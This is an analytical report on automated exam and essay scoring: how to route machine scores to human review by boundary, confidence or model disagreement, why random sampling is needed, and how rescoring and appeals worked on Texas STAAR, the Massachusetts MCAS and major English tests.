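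Boundary review makes sense when the main question is whether someone passes. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the engine's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four marks. If the engine gives a candidate 61, there is roughly a 40% chance that they deserve less than 60. For a score of 70, the chance is below 1%. Reviewing scores from 56 to 64 would therefore cover most of the doubtful results.

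The organisation has to review scores on both sides of the boundary. If it looks only at narrow fails, it can correct scores that are too low but not those that are too high. Boundary review also requires a known boundary, and universities set their own minimum scores on English tests, so almost any score can be close to some university's minimum. This method would also miss an essay that deserved 75 but got 40 because the software lost half of the text.

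Detecting unusual responses is a separate task from estimating confidence. An engine may give a high score, with high confidence, to a memorised essay on the wrong topic because its grammar and vocabulary are good. To detect such responses, software can compare the answer with the question, with other candidates' answers and with known texts.

Different scores for similar answers may also signal that a response needs human review. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose that a language model compare small groups of scored answers and flag such inconsistencies, along with low-confidence scores, for the instructor. They tested the models' marking but not this way of selecting answers for review, so its value is unknown.

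### Calibration and confident errors

Routing by confidence is the most common of these designs in automated scoring, and Texas uses it for its state school tests. The design depends on two easily confused properties of the confidence figure.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and *discrimination* is how well confidence separates right scores from wrong ones. If an engine is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence for every essay, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which essays people review. A badly calibrated engine might report 60% confidence for every right score and 50% for every wrong one, yet a threshold of 55% would send all its errors to a person.

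Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Even a well-calibrated engine gives some wrong scores with high confidence. In the routing example, the 8,000 essays that nobody reviews include 400 wrong scores. If the engine reports 95% confidence for each of these essays, it is perfectly calibrated on them, since 5% of the scores are wrong. The organisation can use that figure to predict how many errors will go unreviewed, but not to identify them.

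Some confident errors don't show up as poor calibration. A trained engine's confidence usually reflects how clearly a response resembles others that people gave the same score. If those people undervalued informal writing, the engine can give an informal essay too low a score with high confidence. A calibration check against the same people's marks would count that score as right. The same problem can arise when software damages the response before scoring. The shortened essay in the completed record went to a person because the engine's confidence was 0.58, but an engine could easily be confident that an essay with no conclusion deserves a 3.

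### Two studies of routing by confidence

An early study, *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022), set the threshold to limit scoring error. The test's administrators chose an acceptable average error. Using answers with known marks, software then found the threshold that let the engine score the most answers without exceeding that error. People marked every answer below the threshold.

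The researchers tried this with a neural network on 10 English and 17 Japanese short-answer questions. The combined error came close to the target in most settings. They compared three ways of estimating confidence, including the network's own probability for its score and the answer's similarity to training answers with that score. The choice of method made little difference to whether they met the target. Agreement between human markers mattered more. Under the strictest target, the engine could score about twice the share of answers on questions where markers agreed well as it could on the others.

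Funayama and colleagues assumed that human markers make no errors, which means setting d to 100% and s to 0. Under that assumption, the routing example would leave 400 wrong scores instead of 608. An organisation that sets its threshold this way would therefore promise more accuracy than its reviewers can deliver.

Language models can state their confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested this in April 2026 at Khan Academy, a US provider of online lessons. Three small models read conversations in which high-school students explained their maths to a chatbot. For each of 2,100 decisions, the model judged whether the student had met a criterion, then gave the probability that its judgement was correct. Three experts had made the same decisions, and their majority view served as the reference.

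When confidence fell below a threshold, a larger model from the same company made the decision. The study measures how well confidence selects cases. It doesn't measure how well people correct them, because no person was involved at that stage.

| Small model | AUROC | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Decisions passed on | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, with routing | Kappa, large model alone |
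|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 4 points | 7% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 7 points | 47% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 10 points | 13% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Haiku's confidence was the most useful for choosing which decisions to pass to the larger model. Its kappa, which measures agreement with the experts corrected for chance, was 0.83 on the decisions it kept but only 0.21 on the 7% it passed on, so those were much harder. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, and nearly half of its decisions went to the larger model. If people reviewed those decisions instead, they would have a large workload. Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, nearly always close to 100%, so a threshold could do little to separate its decisions. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence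 figure limits how well the whole arrangement can work.

Gemini Flash-Lite agreed more closely with the experts than GPT-5.4 nano did, but its confidence was less informative, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a model for routing. An organisation should measure AUROC on its own responses.

The experts disagreed on 213 of the decisions. On these, AUROC fell to 0.62 for Haiku, 0.60 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.51 for Gemini Flash-Lite. The majority view may be wrong in such cases, which would make any confidence measure look less accurate than it is. But Burleigh included only yes-or-no maths criteria on which experts agreed well overall, so confidence may be less useful for scoring essays, where disagreement is much more common.

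The larger models also did poorly on the cases they received, with kappas of only 0.47 to 0.67. Human reviewers could find these cases hard too. If they corrected only 40% of the wrong scores among routed essays and changed 6% of the right scores to wrong ones, the routing example would end with 736 wrong scores instead of 608. Most of the advantage over random review would disappear, even though the rule would still send half of the errors to reviewers.

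The main benefits of routing in Burleigh's study were speed and cost. Routing from Haiku to Claude Opus 4.6 cost 76% less than using Opus for everything. These benefits matter for a chatbot that has to reply immediately, but they are a weak reason to accept lower agreement in a high-stakes exam, because Opus cost less than one cent per decision.

### Disagreement between models

If several models score each response, the organisation can send the responses with the widest spread of scores to a person. Yeadon and colleagues tested this in their physics study, using the average of the models' marks as the final mark.

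The method looked very effective on 1,151 school and textbook questions, most worth one or two marks. The 20% of answers on which five models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the error. If a person marked those answers, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all answers.

Part of this result comes from averaging. When models disagree on a one-mark question, their average is always wrong. If three models give the mark and two don't, for example, the average is 0.6, but the correct score is either 0 or 1. A majority vote might have given the right mark, so an exam that used one could gain less from this kind of routing. The answers also came from GPT-3.5, not from students.

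The method was less useful for other kinds of work. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.85 for the short questions, but 0.40 for university exam questions, 0.13 for scientific plots and −0.28 for essays. Choosing responses by disagreement was no better than choosing at random for the plots, and worse for the essays.

Unreliable human marks can explain the essay result, since pairs of human markers ranked the essays in almost unrelated orders (an average correlation of 0.05). They don't explain the result for the plots, which people marked consistently. Yeadon and colleagues note that the models' remaining errors on the plots were small differences in level and did not occur where the models disagreed. On a question with one right answer, by contrast, at least one of two disagreeing models must be wrong.

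Disagreement also can't reveal errors that every model makes. When the models had the official solutions, all five gave no marks to 12 answers that the human markers considered fully correct, and full marks to two that the markers considered worthless. Without the solutions, all five gave no marks to nine answers that people had given full marks, including an exact calculation of 9.361 yards where the textbook's answer was 9.4. When given deliberately false solutions, all five gave no marks to five longer answers that were entirely right. A misprint in a mark scheme or a bias that the models share could therefore produce many wrong scores without any disagreement.

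### Why good routing still needs a random sample

Reviewers who see only routed responses cannot find errors in the rest. If the engine starts to give informal essays low scores with high confidence, the review queue will look the same as before. The organisation can discover the problem only by having people mark some responses that no rule selected.

The size of the random sample depends on how precisely the organisation wants to know the error rate. For a 95% margin of error, the formula is:

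sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

To estimate an error rate of 8% to within two percentage points, the organisation needs about 707 responses (1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.02²). Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many.

A smaller sample may be enough to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 responses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An organisation that finds no errors in 300 responses can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If it finds even one error, it has to calculate a higher limit.

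These sample sizes apply separately to each group or task the organisation wants to check. If one group makes up a tenth of the candidates, a sample of 707 will include only about 71 of its members. With an error rate of 8%, the margin of error for that group would be more than six percentage points, so the sample could easily miss an error rate twice as high as everyone else's.

A random sample also lets the organisation estimate c, the share of errors that routing finds. Suppose careful marking shows that the 2,000 routed essays contain 400 wrong scores. The organisation then marks 456 of the other 8,000 at random and finds an error rate of 5%, with a margin of two points. Those 8,000 essays therefore contain between 240 and 560 wrong scores, so routing found between 42% and 63% of the total. Without the random sample, the organisation would know that routing found 400 errors, but not what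 share of the total they made up.

As with other reference marks, several people should mark the sample blind where possible. They also shouldn't know whether a response came from the random sample or the routing rule, because routing suggests that the response's score may be wrong.

Random sampling does take reviewers away from the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose the organisation can still review only 2,000 essays and uses 700 of those reviews for a random sample. If the 1,300 least confident scores contain 40% of the errors, adding the random sample raises c to about 45%. With the same rates of correction and spoiling as before, 634 wrong scores would remain instead of 608. Accepting 26 more wrong scores in 10,000 seems reasonable in order to learn whether the routing works, especially since the sample may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of candidates.

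### How current language tests divide the scoring

The main English tests use people in very different ways. People score IELTS tests. IELTS advertises that people mark each Writing test twice and that candidates take the Speaking test face to face with an examiner. IDP, one of the test's owners, says two to four examiners mark each Writing test. The hybrid approach that IELTS recommends as good practice in its article on automated marking is therefore not how it scores these tests.

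Cambridge, another of the owners, does use hybrid marking for the writing papers in several of its own digital exams, including B2 First and C1 Advanced. Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* (2025) explains that each exam has its own engine, trained on tens of thousands of responses marked by examiners. Examiners then mark three kinds of response: those selected by a confidence model, unusual ones that may involve cheating, and a percentage chosen at random. A candidate may receive either the engine's score or an examiner's.

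This arrangement addresses the main weaknesses of choosing responses by confidence alone. The guide doesn't give the confidence threshold, the percentage of responses reviewed at random or the error rate among scores that no person checked, so an outsider can't calculate how many wrong scores remain. Cambridge English promises, though, that any score from the engine will be as reliable as a certified examiner's.

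Pearson uses double marking for part of PTE Academic, a test that universities and immigration authorities accept. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, AI scores every response, and a person also marks the content of responses to seven of the 22 question types, including essays and descriptions of images. If the two scores differ, a second person decides. The human markers see only the response, without the candidate's name or photograph. Pearson introduced this scoring model in August 2025 to better detect copied or unoriginal responses.

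According to the weights in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the seven question types with human marking account for about 54% of the overall score. A response that scores 0 for content gets no other points, so a person who recognises a memorised answer can greatly lower its score. But reading aloud and repeating sentences, which are not among the seven, make up about a quarter of the Speaking score.

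Only the machine scores pronunciation and fluency, even on the double-marked questions. Pearson presents this as a protection because no person can penalise a candidate's accent, but IELTS warns that software has more difficulty analysing heavily accented speech. Removing human prejudice doesn't show that the engine treats accents equally. To check that, Pearson would need people to score pronunciation in a random sample of responses from each language group, even if those marks didn't count towards results.

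Duolingo uses AI for all its scores and people mainly to check whether responses are genuine. Duolingo explains on its website that its software flags off-topic and gibberish answers for proctors, who supervise the test. Proctors also review every spoken response for a good-faith effort. This is a wide check for cheating, but it doesn't check whether responses deserved their scores.

Duolingo's experts look for scoring problems in statistics about the whole test. The technical manual (Duolingo, 2025) describes a weekly meeting where they review scores, differences between groups of candidates, repeat test-takers' results and the performance of individual questions. These reviews can detect a sudden shift in scoring, but a single essay that the AI scored wrongly with high confidence would not stand out.

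The case for this design therefore depends heavily on the engine's accuracy. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) reports that AI and human scores agree about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two people's scores do. The technical manual instead reports correlations between the engine and people of 0.84 for speaking and 0.85 for writing, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 between two people. A correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that two scores agree 85% of the time, and it doesn't provide the error rate e needed for the formula. The comparison also slightly favours the engine, because the manual compares the engine's scores with averaged human ratings, while the figures for two people come from single responses.

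Along with each candidate's scores, Duolingo sends universities one writing sample and one speaking sample, so an admissions officer who doubts a result can read or listen to the candidate's own work.

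## Handling appeals and rescoring

If no rule sends a wrong score to a reviewer, it stands until someone outside the organisation notices it. In spring 2026, Texas schools made 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on the state's reading tests, and more than 13,300 scores went up. Schools chose the cases, and the process could only raise scores, so these figures don't measure how often the original scores were wrong.

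### How Texas scores written answers

Pupils in grades 3 to 8 and in several high-school courses take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The results can determine whether a pupil graduates or has to take remedial lessons. The state also uses them to grade schools from A to F, and it can replace a district's elected board if a school keeps failing.

Since December 2023, an engine from the testing company Cambium Assessment has scored most written answers in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state trained it on 3,000 responses that people had scored twice, and expected to cut its temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine uses features such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, as well as features related to meaning.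 Each essay gets marks for ideas (0 to 3) and conventions (0 to 2). One model predicts the first human marker's marks, another predicts the second marker's, and the engine combines them into a score out of 10. Soon after the exam, Cambium retrained the engine on new answers that people had scored.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires at least 25% of responses to go to human scorers. In spring 2024 the share was 28.2% of 9.7 million responses. For essays it was 29.2%: 9.0% chosen at random, 3.7% that looked unusual, and 16.5% on which the engine had low confidence. The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their own score became final, so it is inaccurate to say, as news reports usually do, that people review a quarter of the scores.

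Another 10% of essays got an automatic 0 that no person checked. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or consisted mainly of text copied from the exam.

Parents and schools can challenge a score, but the district must submit the request. A person then rescores the answer. The agency's 2023 document waives the fee if the score changes, while the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, a manual for district coordinators, sets a $50 fee if the score does not improve. The two rules have the same effect because a rescore cannot lower a score.

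House Bill 8, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, added free automatic rescoring. If one more point for writing would lift a pupil to the next of the four performance levels, the state must rescore the writing without a request. According to the Texas Education Agency (2026), the requirement starts in 2027–28, but the agency introduced the practice in December 2025.

### What the rescoring figures can show

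*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), a Texas Tribune article that the television station KSAT also published, gives the number of requests for three years. The 2025 figure for raised scores comes from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025), published while the agency was still processing that year's requests.

| Spring | Requests on reading tests | Scores raised | Success rate |
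|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

The 2024 figure may be too low for a fair comparison. Dallas alone said it requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, although its count may include other subjects or several answers from one test.

Ordinary disagreement about essays could produce a success rate close to the 21% in 2026, so that rate does not mean that 21% of the challenged scores were clearly wrong. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and human markers gave the same total for ideas, on the reported scale of 0 to 6, to only about 54% of essays. Their averages were almost equal, so the human total was higher for roughly a fifth of essays. If Texas had sent that sample for rescoring and kept only the increases, it would have raised about a fifth of the marks for ideas,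 even though the engine was not harsh on average.

In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the use of automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. That is true of a single rescore, but a large set could show whether the engine was too harsh, because harshness would produce more increases than decreases. Texas's published results can't show this because they contain no decreases.

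Some rescoring results are hard to explain as ordinary scoring disagreement. In 2025, about 70% of third-grade rescoring requests led to higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. By contrast, in the 2024 random sample, the engine and human markers differed by more than one point on ideas in only 7% of third-grade essays. Dallas may have picked out the most obviously wrong scores, so these results don't show how common the problem was, but they are a good reason to investigate the third-grade scores that nobody challenged.

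KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) describes how districts near San Antonio took very different approaches to rescoring. Somerset submitted four tests, and three scores went up. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597, and 144 scores changed. Scores changed on 29% of the tests it submitted from grades 3 to 8 and 8% of those from high school. Northside used a statistical model to choose campuses, then sent 60 tests from one of them, and three pupils reached a higher performance level. North East sent none because it expected no benefit to its scores or ratings. These results depend on how districts chose tests as well as on the quality of the scoring.

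Strategy may also explain why the success rate fell as requests tripled. Compared with 2025, districts made about 43,000 more requests and gained about 7,000 more corrections, or one for every six extra requests. Some of the new cases were probably weaker. One district said that because the state now rescored pupils one point below a level, it submitted those two points below.

The rise in requests isn't good evidence that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes it to greater awareness among districts. Cases also became easier to find in spring 2026, when districts could first download written answers for a whole campus or district at once, a change the Texas Education Agency (2025) had announced. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees the requests as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores, and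 both explanations could be true.

Nearly 90% of the districts and charter networks that submitted requests had at least one score raised. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because a district that submits ten tests, each with a 21% chance of an increase, has about a 90% chance of at least one increase.

The share of answers changed by rescoring doesn't measure the engine's error rate, because schools requested rescores for just 2% of pupils. The state's defenders can point out that fewer than 0.5% of written answers on reading tests changed. The 13,300 increases equal 0.42% of the 3.2 million pupils who took the tests, or about 0.14% of answers if each pupil wrote three, as in 2024. But those percentages would be the same even if 5% of the pupils whose tests weren't rescored, about 157,000, had a wrong score. The state's random sample is much better evidence of how well the engine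 scores.

### Corrections to scores that people gave

Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had originally given 58% and people 42%. If people scored about 29% of essays, as in 2024, their scores were about 1.8 times as likely to be corrected as the engine's:

(42% ÷ 29%) ÷ (58% ÷ 71%) ≈ 1.8

This does not show that people mark less accurately than the engine. The engine's share includes the 10% of essays that got an automatic 0, and few schools would pay to challenge the score of an eight-word essay. Without those essays, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

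Human markers also got harder essays. In 2024, more than half of the essays they scored reached them because the engine had low confidence. Two markers gave these essays identical marks about 55% of the time, compared with 67% in the random sample. A second marker would therefore change more of these scores even if the first had marked as carefully as usual. This could account for much of the remaining difference, though the calculation applies 2024 figures to 2026.

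The figures also don't show how many requests concerned human scores and how many concerned AI scores. If 42% of the requests were about human scores, the success rate would be the same for both. The agency could settle this by publishing separate request counts for answers first scored by people and those first scored by AI.

In 2025, the agency told one superintendent that these discrepancies came from the variability of judging writing, not from automated scoring. The 42% figure supports the first claim, since scores given by people also clearly change on a second reading. But it doesn't rule out a fault in the scoring engine, which could affect a particular grade or kind of answer even if human markers also make errors.

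### The fault that a teacher found in Massachusetts

In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state's MCAS tests did not match their essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and a third essay had received 0 out of 7 when a district official thought it deserved 6. According to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, the state's testing contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The summary mentions one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average almost ten per district, so some districts must have had many more.

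AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* reports that the state already had people routinely review 10% of the essays that AI had scored. If the sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, so the check probably failed because nobody recognised them as a pattern, not because the sample was too small to include any.

The affected essays would have been easy to miss in summary statistics. If people and the engine normally disagreed on 30% of essays, a sample of 75,000 would contain 22,500 disagreements, and the fault would account for fewer than 1% of them. Even if the fault took three points off every affected essay, the state average would fall by less than 0.01 points.

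A teacher can see without statistics that a score of 0 on a good essay is wrong. The teacher in Lowell also noticed that the AI had taken off points for missing quotation marks that were actually there. An organisation could find such cases itself by having someone read the responses with the largest disagreements in its random sample. It should also let candidates or their teachers see the response and its marks together, since they can't spot a mismatch from the total score alone.

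### Re-marking an appealed response

As in other reviews, the person who re-marks an appealed response should not see the original score or know why they received the response. The organisation can mix appealed responses with ordinary ones so that markers cannot tell them apart. Texas's 2023 description says that people do the rescoring, but not whether they see the first score.

A single new mark isn't enough to replace the original score, because it may be no more accurate. It is better to have two people mark the response blind, and to change the original score only if their average differs from it by more than the normal tolerance. If there is a clear fault, such as a missing paragraph, the score should be corrected however small the difference.

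The organisation has to say, before anyone appeals, whether a score can go down. Texas's rule protects pupils from losing a pass because they appealed, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who gets a second mark. Suppose each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. A candidate who keeps the higher of two independent marks gains an average of 0.56 points (1 ÷ √π) over an equally good candidate with one mark. When candidates compete for a fixed number of places, someone else may lose a place as a result.

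Allowing rescoring to lower scores as well as raise them is more accurate and seems fairer for competitive tests, but it could deter a candidate who has narrowly passed one part and needs a few more points in another. For a school exam without fixed places, there is a reasonable case for protecting the original result. The organisation should still record the new mark when it is lower, so that it can compare how many scores would have fallen with how many rose.

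Texas's automatic rescores would be especially useful for this comparison because schools do not choose them. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR Grades 3–8 2026 Test Administration Reporting Student Data File Format* adds a field for these rescores, so the agency could publish their results separately. The policy currently favours higher results because it checks pupils just below a level but not those just above it. If 1,000 essays by pupils one point below a level went to a second marker and ordinary disagreement raised a fifth of them, 200 pupils would move up, while equally uncertain scores just above the level would stay the same.

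Whatever the outcome, the candidate should get the new markers' reasons for each part of the rubric. For the 0 in Lowell, a useful decision would give the new mark for each criterion and state that the engine had wrongly deducted points for quotation marks. If the score stays the same, the reasons matter even more, because the candidate has to decide whether to take the appeal further, including by using any legal right to contest the decision.

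How quickly an appeal is decided also affects its value. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests in 2025, and seven pupils moved from failing to passing. One of them could stay in basketball training, and others avoided remedial English. But the results arrived weeks after the school year ended, and until then these pupils believed they had failed. An organisation should postpone consequences such as remedial classes until it has decided the appeal.

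### Searching for similar cases

When an appeal succeeds, the organisation needs to find out whether the cause could have affected other candidates. It may not need to do anything more about a difference of opinion between two careful markers, but it does need to act on a software fault, an error in the mark scheme or a repeated bias in the engine, because other candidates will have wrong scores for the same reason without knowing it.

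The search for other misscored essays should start from the cause of the error. In Massachusetts, software could have listed every essay that lost points for missing quotation marks but contained some, and every long essay that scored 0. Cognia rescored the affected essays and then re-examined random batches. Random batches can reveal unsuspected faults, but they can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects 1,400 of 750,000 essays, a batch of 300 has a 57% chance of containing none of the affected essays.

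A high rate of successful appeals in one group should prompt a search for the cause if it is unknown. For the third-grade tests in Texas, the agency could have had people blind-mark a random sample of unchallenged third-grade essays and compared the results with other grades. If the scores were too low, it could have rescored the whole grade.

In its 2026 annual review, Texas had experts check questions that pupils answer with a word, number or phrase, none of which the essay-scoring engine had scored. The experts gave credit for some answers that the original rules had rejected. An agency spokesperson gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of about 27,200 pupils.

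This review helped about twice as many pupils as the 64,489 requests did, and nobody had to apply or pay. It was also much easier than searching essays, because once experts accept "ferst", a computer can find every pupil who typed it. To find essays with the same fault, the organisation needs the details in each score's record.

### Fees and unequal access

The $50 fee affects districts and families differently. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34% received higher scores. At $50 each, the other 66% would cost the district about $170,000, but it could expect a fairly steady success rate across so many tests. The rescores also helped five of its schools improve their ratings. A family with one test and a 21% chance of success would probably lose $50. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most pupils come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would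 take the risk.

Across Texas, unsuccessful rescoring requests in 2026 would cost districts up to $2.6 million, or about $190 for every score raised. A pupil's chance of a correction therefore depends partly on whether the district has the money, the staff to read essays and a reason to care about that pupil's performance level. A district may gain nothing by challenging a badly wrong score if the pupil is far from any boundary between performance levels.

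Refunding the fee after a successful appeal does not solve this, because the candidate must first risk losing the money. Automatic rescoring is fairer because it reaches every pupil in the same position, whatever their district can afford. In some Texas districts it also freed money for further requests, so the remaining fee still favours districts that can afford to pay it.

An organisation could limit the number of appeals by giving every candidate one free re-mark and charging only for repeated requests with no new grounds. Where schools apply on behalf of pupils, it could set each school's free allowance in proportion to its number of candidates, while letting families apply directly. Re-marking all 64,489 Texas requests would take one person about 5,400 hours at five minutes per response. That is a substantial cost, but the agency estimates that having people score everything would cost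 an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Some of the money saved by automated scoring could pay for free appeals.

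## Weighing reviewability against reliability

An appeal is easier to decide when the person handling it can see why the engine gave the score. An organisation might therefore choose a model whose scores people can check, even if it is wrong more often than an opaque one. This choice gives candidates more accurate results only if fewer wrong scores remain after review.

### When the less accurate model leaves fewer wrong scores

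Suppose an opaque model gives 5% of responses a wrong score, and reviewers correct 30% of the wrong scores they see. A reviewable model gives 8% a wrong score, but it lists the points it credited, so reviewers correct 70% of the wrong scores they see. The formula for remaining errors gives these results, ignoring right scores that reviewers spoil:

| Wrong scores that reach a reviewer | Still wrong, opaque model | Still wrong, reviewable model |
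|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8% |
| Half | 4.25% | 5.2% |
| All | 3.5% | 2.4% |

If c is the share of wrong scores that reach a reviewer, the two models do equally well when:

0.05 × (1 − 0.3c) = 0.08 × (1 − 0.7c)

This gives c = 0.03 ÷ 0.041, or about 73%. The reviewable model is better only above that point. If the organisation picked responses at random, it would have to review 73% of them. A good routing rule would need fewer reviews, but small changes in the assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

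| Change to the example | Share of wrong scores that must reach a reviewer |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The reviewable model gets 6% wrong, not 8% | 37% |
| Reviewers correct 60% of the reviewable model's errors, not 70% | 91% |
| Reviewers correct 50% of the reviewable model's errors, not 70% | The reviewable model is never better |
| Reviewers correct 50% of the opaque model's errors, not 30% | 97% |
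| The opaque model gets 3% wrong, not 5% | The reviewable model is never better |

The 5% and 8% error rates are invented, but any organisation with reference marks can measure its own. The 30% and 70% correction rates are guesses. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 31% of one kind of error and about 80% of others, but their comparison was between difficult and obvious errors, not between an opaque model and a reviewable one. A direct test would plant both models' errors in the same markers' work, but nobody seems to have published one.

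The fact-checking AI that Jain and colleagues studied was wrong about 12.3% of 1,918 sentences, or roughly 236. People judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest, and it was wrong about 39.5% of those, or roughly 111. Reviewers therefore saw 47% of the system's errors. If the same share reached reviewers in the example, the opaque model would leave 4.3% of scores wrong and the reviewable model 5.4%.

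Sending people more cases would not necessarily have helped. In Jain and colleagues' study, workers judged every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. When workers had no assistance, combining their judgements with the AI's beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74. Above that, people received too many sentences that the AI judged better than they did. An exam organisation could hit the same limit before reviewers saw 73% of the errors.

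The two models may also differ in how well their confidence figures identify errors. If 47% of the opaque model's errors reached a reviewer, the reviewable model would leave fewer wrong scores only if at least 66% of its errors reached one.

### Whether accuracy requires opacity

The example assumes that a reviewable model is less accurate. *ArguLens* (2026), which describes an open-source essay-scoring system, similarly assumes that engines with readable features are limited in accuracy, and that neural networks are more accurate but opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary.

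When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance far more by using the results of interpretable models to find and correct faults in the data. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, yet three rules based on age and past crimes predict about as well.

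Rudin makes the claim most strongly for data that already consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or the age of a cable. A person or a model must first turn an essay into features, and much of the difficulty of marking lies in that step. Rudin also accepts that some fields might need a black box, but reports that none of the many applications in her experience had needed one.

The evidence from scoring partly supports Rudin. Kim and colleagues found that their readable engine fell short of the best opaque one by 0.04 QWK in science, 0.08 on questions about informational texts and 0.09 on questions about literature. The gap was smallest in science, where the expected points are probably easiest to list. Williamson notes that opaque scoring systems do not always outperform other automated ones. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found some conventional machine-learning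 methods more accurate than language models, sometimes by a wide margin. The language models gave fuller explanations, but according to the paper, researchers have not sufficiently investigated their accuracy.

The size of the accuracy loss matters more than whether there is one. Chaudhary and colleagues' essay engine, which calculates its grade from eight readable qualities, was at worst 1.3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. If the reviewable model in the example got 6.3% of scores wrong instead of 8%, the break-even point would fall from 73% to 45%, just below the share that Jain and colleagues' routing achieved. But this assumes that reviewers would correct 70% of the model's errors, and a quality such as "critical thinking" may be too vague for them to do so.

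The interpretability that Rudin defends does not guarantee that a person can review a score, but Rudin suggests it could help by showing people what a model leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. If the model were transparent, they could see that they had to consider it themselves. Similarly, a marker who knows that a scoring engine has no feature for answering an objection knows to check whether the candidate has answered one.

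A test designer can sometimes make scores easier to review without changing the model. Williamson describes Randy Bennett's 2004 proposal to design the test and its scoring engine together. The question about banning phones could have separate boxes for the candidate's position, an example, an objection and a reply. A reviewer could then check each mark in seconds. However, the boxes would provide some of the argument's structure, so the question would no longer measure whether a candidate can organise an argument unaided.

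### How much opacity to accept

Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), in *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores*, take a middle position. They want engines to be transparent and to reward only the construct the test is meant to measure, as far as that is currently feasible. But they argue that many engines cannot reach high accuracy without some features that are hard to explain. According to Williamson, they would accept an engine's scores as valid if people can explain significant portions of its features and relate them to the construct, and if the scores are at least as accurate as human ones.

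This standard appeals mainly because it is achievable. Williamson objects that nobody has defined "significant portions" or "explainable", and suggests measuring how much of the variation in scores the explainable features account for. This is better than counting features, because a few of them may account for most of the variation.

Even a high figure could hide a serious fault. Suppose explainable features account for 90% of the variation in an engine's scores. The other 10% might be small random errors. It might also be a large penalty that falls on one candidate in ten, for a reason unrelated to the explainable features. The size of that penalty, in standard deviations of the engine's scores, follows from the formula for the variance that a penalty creates:

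0.1 × 0.9 × penalty² = 0.1

The penalty is about 1.05 standard deviations, enough to ruin a result. The engine could still be more accurate overall than a single human marker, since human marking error can easily make up a quarter of the variation in marks. It would then meet both of Ferrara and Qunbar's conditions. Comparing groups would reveal the penalty only if the organisation thought to compare the right ones.

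The two conditions help the organisation decide which engines to consider, but they don't cover what happens after an engine gives a score. The opaque model and the reviewable one in the example could both satisfy them, so the organisation still has to find out which engine leaves fewer wrong scores.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

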